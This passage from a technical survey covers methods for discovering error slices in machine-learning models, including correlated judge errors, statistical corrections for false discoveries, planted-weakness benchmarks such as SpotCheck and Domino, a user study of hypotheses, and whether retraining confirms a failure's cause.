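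With five correct attempts this is 120/360, or one third, so a single wrong attempt lowers it a lot. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each of 16 attempts had an independent 3% chance of failing, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated on certain questions, which should help in discovering their cause.

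But the cause is usually more specific than a skill. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three together. A label such as "spatial reasoning" can't explain this difference, because it applies to all four questions. An engineer can look for the cause by comparing the hard question with the other three and then changing the details that differ one at a time.

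Testing each question once is not enough, because a model that fails a question one time in six will pass a single test five times out of six. About half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model sometimes answered correctly.

People's sense of difficulty also poorly predicts where models fail. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found easier tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). Visual mistakes, mostly about position or number, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped little with these, as reducing one model's reasoning effort lowered its strict score by only 3.1 points on vision, compared with 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol tasks. A model labelled the causes of error, and a second model agreed 84% of the time, but people only spot-checked these labels.

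In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. VLTest can't find failures like the riddle example, because it discards changes that alter the correct answer.

The questions were selected because they caused errors, so none of these rates applies to everyday use. But nearly all of the 18 models came out after the questions were collected, so at least some weaknesses found in earlier models persist in later ones.

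### Whether the judge shares the weakness

A model judge may have the same weaknesses as the target. Suppose a target gets 40 of 100 questions about partly hidden cows wrong, but only 10% of other questions. If the judge makes the same mistake on 30 of those 40, it will mark those 30 answers correct and report a 10% error rate for partly hidden cows too, so the weakness goes undetected.

This does happen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation *r*, the judges carry about as much information as

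*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 for ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a so-called decision model.

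When vision-language models judge answers about images, they tend to prefer the more informative answer and pay little attention to the picture, according to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026). *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that a judge's decision stays the same when only the presentation changes, and changes when the outcome does.

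Still, a shared mistake can only hide a failure. When the judge marks the target's answer wrong, the two disagree, so they can't have made the same mistake. The objection therefore weakens a finding of no failures much more than a list of discovered failures. That list can still be wrong because of the judge's other mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer, and the 75% agreement in Jain and colleagues' study suggests that these are common.

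The severity of the problem depends on which model judges the answers and what it can check them against. Jain and colleagues' verifier is the most exposed because it comes from the same model family as its targets and has no correct answer to check against. VLTest's judge comes from a different family and is given the correct answer to the original question. The judge in *Humanity's First Exam* also has an answer key, but keys can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found faulty reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from a well-known expert-level exam. DASH adds an object detector, which at least fails in different ways from a language model.

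Software repair tasks need no judge, because a repair is correct if the software passes its tests. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) look for slices among repair tasks given to a coding agent, a language model that edits software and runs commands. They group the tasks by how the agent worked, for example how much it jumped between exploring, editing and testing. Such a slice may help explain a failure, but an engineer can't use it to predict one before the agent starts the task.

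Human judges can mislead too. When EvalTree ranked models by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one branch. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters preferred models that complied over those that refused, so the low ranking reflected the voters' preferences rather than a weakness in GPT-4. Results also depend on which people do the judging. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one automated judge's scores for text summaries with human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers. Jain and colleagues also used crowdworkers, although saying what is in a photo takes less expertise than rating a summary.

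People are probably most useful for checking visual questions, which are easy for them but hard for models. They are less useful for checking everyday reasoning, where *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models make similar mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how often judges are wrong and which mistakes they share. For slice discovery, that set has to include answers the judge accepted. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers their judge had marked wrong, and it rated only 3% of them defensible. That review could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted, which may be the more common error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checks written answers for required elements. It marked 10.4% of the missing elements as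 present and 0.1% of the present elements as missing. The judge also had error slices, since 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist items.

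## Telling a real weakness from a false one

A list of error slices can be wrong even when the judge grades every answer correctly, because the methods select for mistakes. In a hypothetical example from Plumb and colleagues, a model recognises 90% of the zebras that appear with people. A method that returns only the other 10% produces a coherent group, "zebras with people", with zero accuracy. An engineer who takes the group as typical will conclude that the model always fails on such photos. More photos don't help, because they only give the method more mistakes to return.

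Chance has a similar effect. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time under each of 200 conditions, and an engineer tests every condition five times. The probability of at least three failures is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The model will therefore seem to fail most of the time under about 12 of the 200 conditions, although none is worse than the others. If the true failure rate is 10%, this will happen under about two. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of the same problem in small datasets, where most slices contain few examples and many large gaps are due to chance.

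### Fresh data and corrected tests

New data removes both effects. Suppose that 10 of the 200 conditions really do cause failures 70% of the time and the other 190 do so 20% of the time. Five tests each will flag about eight of the real weaknesses and eleven false ones, so more than half of the list is wrong. The engineer then tests the 19 flagged conditions on 20 new scenes each and keeps those that fail at least 60% of the time. About seven of the eight real weaknesses survive. A false one survives about once in 10,000 tries. (Revelio's retests served the same purpose.)

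New inputs used to test a suspected weakness must be chosen because they match its description, without looking at the model's answers. Domino can assign new photos to its groups, but its mixture model uses the tested model's predictions, so the groups would tend to collect mistakes among new photos too.

Other researchers had reported that an image classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, by relying on the hands of people holding them, which suggests that it should fail on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues tested this on new photos from Google Images. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. "Without people" was therefore too broad a description of the weakness, since the classifier did almost as well on tench in nets. The drop for underwater photos is probably real, because five of the six errors would fall in that group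 by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The weakness is mild, though, as accuracy on those photos was still 88%.

An engineer who can't collect new data can correct for the number of conditions tested. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains the simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 200 conditions and a 5% limit, a condition passes only if its result would arise by chance less than 0.025% of the time. No result from five scenes could pass, because a condition with a 20% failure rate fails in all five 0.032% of the time. If the engineer sets some data aside and tests only the 19 flagged conditions on it, the limit for each rises to 0.26%, and ten failures in twenty scenes are enough to pass.

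Other corrections allow a few false alarms but limit their expected share of the reported slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* favours *α-investing*, which sets a budget of acceptable error, uses some of it on each test and restores some after each discovery. This suits a search that tests the most suspicious slices first.

*SubROC* (2025), a method for binary classifiers, combines several of these safeguards. It searches for slices in one part of the data and tests them on the other. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the test part with the same size and class balance, and calculates how often one is as unusual as the slice. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they usually do because slices share many of their inputs.

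The evidence for a weakness depends on the size of the slice as well as the gap between its accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. *FreaAI* (2021) compares a slice of 122 people, on which a model was 68.8% accurate, with one of 8,538 people, on which it was 79.7% accurate. If the model's overall accuracy was 85%, the first slice lies 5 standard errors below it and the second about 14. The evidence is therefore stronger for the smaller gap, though both would be convincing.

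*FreaAI* also questions comparisons with random subsets. The examples in a meaningful slice resemble one another, so its accuracy may differ more from the average than a random subset's would. Twenty photos of the same cow, taken within a minute, are closer to one observation than to twenty. A test that counts them as twenty independent observations will find too many weaknesses.

A slice's gap can be exaggerated even if the slice passes every test, because the search chose it for its extreme result. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they search a clinical trial for patients who respond unusually well. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) treats finding a subgroup and reporting the effect in it as separate problems, and corrects the reported effect for the search. It also recommends simulating data like the trial's to learn how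 often the search declares a subgroup. An engineer could do something similar by shuffling which 85 of the 1,000 cow photos count as mistakes and running the search again. If the search then finds groups that look just as good, the original groups are not evidence of a real weakness.

### Benchmarks with planted weaknesses

To find out how often a method is right, researchers need models whose weaknesses they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, each with a trained model and a planted slice of the data on which it did worse. Of these settings, 984 use faces or everyday images, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Their method, Domino, found the planted slice in 36% of all the settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

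Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give users a false sense of security. Domino's true success rate might be somewhat higher, since it gets no credit for finding weaknesses that nobody planted. The team therefore also simulated models whose other errors were random. The methods often scored higher on these, but perhaps partly because the simulated models had larger performance gaps.

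SpotCheck, the benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, avoids unknown weaknesses by using drawings from their small simulator. The researchers trained 100 models to detect whether a picture contains a square. They planted one to three slices in each model by mislabeling every training image in those slices. The models were about 99% accurate on other images and almost always wrong on the planted slices.

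A reported group belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of its images come from that slice. The method has found the slice if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. The two main scores are

discovery rate = planted slices found / all planted slices

false discovery rate = reported groups that belong to no planted slice / all reported groups

Suppose a planted slice has 100 images and a method reports three groups. The first contains 50 images, 45 of them from the slice. The second contains 45 images, including 40 more from the slice. Together they cover 85 of the slice's 100 images, so the method has found the slice. The third group counts as a false discovery because only 15 of its 30 images come from the slice. The discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate is one third.

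Plumb and colleagues allow several groups to cover one slice because a person could combine "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" into "zebras". They require coverage because a group that is too narrow can mislead. In some of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was "smiling people" but all the returned images showed smiling women, which might suggest a gender bias that the model doesn't have.

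They repeated the test on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes, and on photos from OpenImages, where the task was to recognise birds. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for COCO, and to 50% and 30% for OpenImages.

| Method | Drawings: discovery rate | Drawings: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
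| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every method did worse on photos than on drawings, despite the looser thresholds. The low false discovery rates are also less reassuring than they look, because they leave out models for which a method found nothing and may count only the groups near the top of the method's list. There are no false discovery rates for photos, because a group that matches no planted slice may show a natural weakness.

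### More weaknesses and narrower ones

As the number of planted slices in a model rose from one to three, the methods' discovery rates fell and their false discovery rates rose. Domino's benchmark may therefore overstate how well such methods work, since Plumb and colleagues say it tests models with only one planted slice.

The methods often failed by merging separate slices into one group. Among the images in slices that PlaneSpot missed, 57% lay in groups that mixed two or more planted slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. Distant cows and cows in fog, for example, can each form a coherent slice, but their union has no simple description. PlaneSpot clusters images partly by the target model's confidence, which is low in every error slice, and this may cause it to group different slices together. The embedding was usually not the cause. Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's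 two-dimensional maps for ten of the worst cases, and in eight of them people could easily see the slices as separate clusters.

Narrower slices are harder to find because they contain fewer images. In the drawings, each attribute has two equally common values, so a slice defined by seven attributes is about a quarter of the size of one defined by five. Clustering can easily merge such a small group into a larger one nearby. Unlike the other methods, Spotlight did not generally do worse on narrower slices, but its results depend heavily on the minimum size that the user sets. In a tuning test, it found 88% of the planted slices with the minimum at 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half at 0.5% or 4%. The two better settings did not find all the same slices, so there may be no single setting that suits a model with both broad and narrow weaknesses.

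PlaneSpot's results also depended on tuning. Its discovery rate on the tuning models was 0.57 when it ignored the target model's confidence and 0.95 when it gave that confidence the best weight. The researchers could choose that weight because they knew the right answers. An engineer with a new model doesn't know them, and may get results closer to 0.57.

All four methods also had more trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

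### The target's embedding or an outside one

Results differ across benchmarks on which embedding works best. In the Domino experiments, outside embeddings did better than the target's own on everyday images. On X-rays, the target's embedding was the worst choice for rare slices and wrong labels, though it was competitive for spurious correlations. On SpotCheck, however, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02 when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the target's embedding.

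*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* compared methods using settings from Domino's benchmark. MCSD performed best, and three older methods ranked in the reverse of their order in SpotCheck. The table shows the share of each method's ten highest-ranked images that came from the planted slice.

| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
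| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot, the best method in SpotCheck, came last in all three columns.

Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP suits photos better than drawings because it learned from pictures on the web. That would explain why Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO, but not why PlaneSpot, which uses the target model's embedding, still came first there.

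The way the researchers planted the weaknesses may explain more. A SpotCheck model gives the wrong answer on nearly every image in the planted slice and the right answer on nearly every other image. To do that, it has to detect the combination of attributes that defines the slice, so its embedding must contain that information. The COCO models also learned from wrong labels. But when a model fails on a rare slice, its embedding may contain no information about what the rare images share.

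If this is right, the target's embedding should work best when the model has learned the wrong rule, and an outside embedding should work best when the model has failed to learn something. An engineer seldom knows in advance which has happened, so it makes sense to run a method with both embeddings.

### Whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones

Few real models are trained on data in which every cow on sand is mislabelled. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting weaknesses, using 50 datasets of drawings. When they mislabelled half of the images in each planted slice, the models learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 of the 50 cases. When they mislabelled 30%, the models did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of training never worked, because the models did about as well on the missing combinations of shapes, colours and textures as on the others.

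The last result shows how simple the drawings are. A small neural network that has learned squares, stripes and the colour orange can apparently recognise an orange striped square, as a person could. It is harder for a model trained only on collapsed lungs with drains to recognise one without a drain.

Even complete mislabelling did not always produce the intended weaknesses in models trained on photos. Plumb and colleagues excluded 25 of their 90 COCO models because each had failed to learn at least one intended weakness. The models most often failed to learn narrower weaknesses, such as "elephants with people", so the remaining models are easier cases on average than the planned set.

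A planted label can also be broader than the real cause of failure. A model may do badly on "elephants with people" only because it fails on elephants that people are riding. A method that returned just the ridden elephants would describe the weakness more accurately, but might be scored as a miss because it covered too little of the planted slice.

These objections apply less to comparisons made under the same conditions. The findings about more numerous and narrower slices held for both drawings and photos, so they probably hold for natural weaknesses too, but the discovery rates will probably differ.

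Chen and colleagues point out that there is no agreed list of the natural error slices a method should find, and no standard way to evaluate the field's methods. Researchers can write a list themselves by studying a model's real errors, as Zhang and colleagues did for their benchmark of individual objects, but it will contain only the slices they notice. The alternative is to let people use a method on an ordinary model and check whether the conclusions they draw are true.

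### What people concluded from the groups

Johnson and colleagues did this with 15 computer-science students. They trained a model on COCO without planting any weaknesses, then examined where it missed airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked mistakes at random each supplied 20 groups of photos. For each group, three students saw 20 photos and each described a kind of photo on which they thought the model did worse, which gave 180 hypotheses.

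The team then looked for photos that matched each description, and they were able to test 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photos than on typical photos of the object.

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
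| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's low score is more credible because some of the researchers who reported it also developed PlaneSpot. On SpotCheck, only 2% of PlaneSpot's groups were false discoveries, but students who relied on its groups of real photos were wrong about half the time. The two figures measure different things.

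Given the baseline's 35%, people can apparently guess some weaknesses from an unsorted set of mistakes, so a method should be judged by how much it improves on the baseline. Reporting Domino's 73% alone would have made the method look more helpful than it was.

Coherent groups did not produce better hypotheses. Across the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the correlation between the number of photos that fit a hypothesis and its correctness was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. This can happen because, for example, 20 misclassified photos of zebras with people fit that description perfectly whether the model fails on all such photos or on a tenth of them.

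This is a problem for methods that treat coherence as the main goal. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* gives coherence more weight than low accuracy when it compares methods. *CB-SLICE* uses the following score to choose which groups of mistakes people should examine first:

(1 − e^(−*N*/τ)) × ½ × (*A* + (1 + *C*)/2)

*N* is the size of the group and τ sets how strongly the score penalises small groups. *A* is 1 if the model gives the same wrong answer for every member, and *C* is the average similarity of the members to the group's centre. If the model mistakes all the misclassified zebras for horses and *C* is 0.8, a large group scores about 0.95. The score sensibly ranks scattered mistakes last, but it doesn't depend on the zebras that the model got right, so the same score can come from an accuracy of 90% or zero.

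The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three described the weakness in the same way for only a quarter of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that they agreed showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. A team could make use of such disagreement by testing every description instead of only the first.

Johnson and colleagues tested their hypotheses on matching photos found with CLIP, which favours clear views. The model recognised 88% of the 100 photos that CLIP ranked as most typical of broccoli, but only 58% of all broccoli photos. The team therefore compared each sample with another that CLIP had chosen. In a small trial with five descriptions, accuracy on matching photos was 47% with their usual search and 30% with a different one. The study's main conclusions held with every search they tried, but whether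 a single hypothesis is correct may depend on how the photos are collected.

The test photos also came from the same pool that the methods had searched, so some of the mistakes that suggested a hypothesis may have helped to confirm it. Testing the hypotheses on photos from another collection would remove this problem. Domino may have had a further advantage because it groups photos with CLIP, which the researchers also used to retrieve the test photos. Having people select the photos would remove that advantage.

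### Whether repair confirms the cause

If an engineer adds photos of cows on sand to the training data and the model improves on sand, that does not show that sand caused the failures. Most of the cows on sand in the earlier example were also far away. If the new photos are similar, they also train the model on distant cows, so it should improve whether sand or distance was the cause. The medical statisticians similarly point out that the property used to define a subgroup may only be correlated with the one that matters.

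A repair can distinguish two causes only if they predict different results. The table shows how accuracy on the existing sand photos should change.

| Photos added to the training data | If sand is the cause | If distance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distant cows on sand | rises | rises |
| Near cows on sand | rises | stays the same |
| Distant cows on grass | stays the same | rises |

The engineer should also train a version of the model with the same number of randomly chosen cow photos, because extra data often helps by itself, as it did in HiBug2's test on bears.

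Real results will be less tidy than the table because repairing one slice can affect others, as Chen and colleagues found when they added photos of sitting white teddy bears. The effect on neighbouring slices is also evidence about the cause of the failure. If those photos had improved the model's performance on other white bears but not on other sitting bears, colour would be the more likely cause.

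A repair can also make the model worse elsewhere, as it did for the unrelated bear slices. According to Plumb and colleagues, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Xu and others, 2022) showed that techniques which fix a single weakness often worsen performance on others.

Alavi's linear model suggests how this can happen. Suppose the cow contributes 1.0 to the score, grass 0.6 and a fence 0.6, because most training photos show all three. A cow on grass without a fence then scores 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, which is safely positive. The engineer retrains the model on many backgrounds until grass no longer counts. If fences are still common in the new photos, training may increase their contribution to 1.1. The same cow now scores 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the model misses it. The diagnosis was correct and the repair worked as intended, but the model now fails on photos it used to get right.

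An engineer who checks only the repaired slice will miss this. Comparing accuracy before and after the repair on every known slice would reveal some of the damage, but the fence may not be among them, so the engineer has to search for error slices again after each repair. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that rely on misleading cues, describes measuring how such cues influence one another as an open problem, and one that is harder when some of the cues are unknown.

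A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. A model may miss cows because they are far away, but if those cows are only a few pixels tall, training it on more photos of them may not help.
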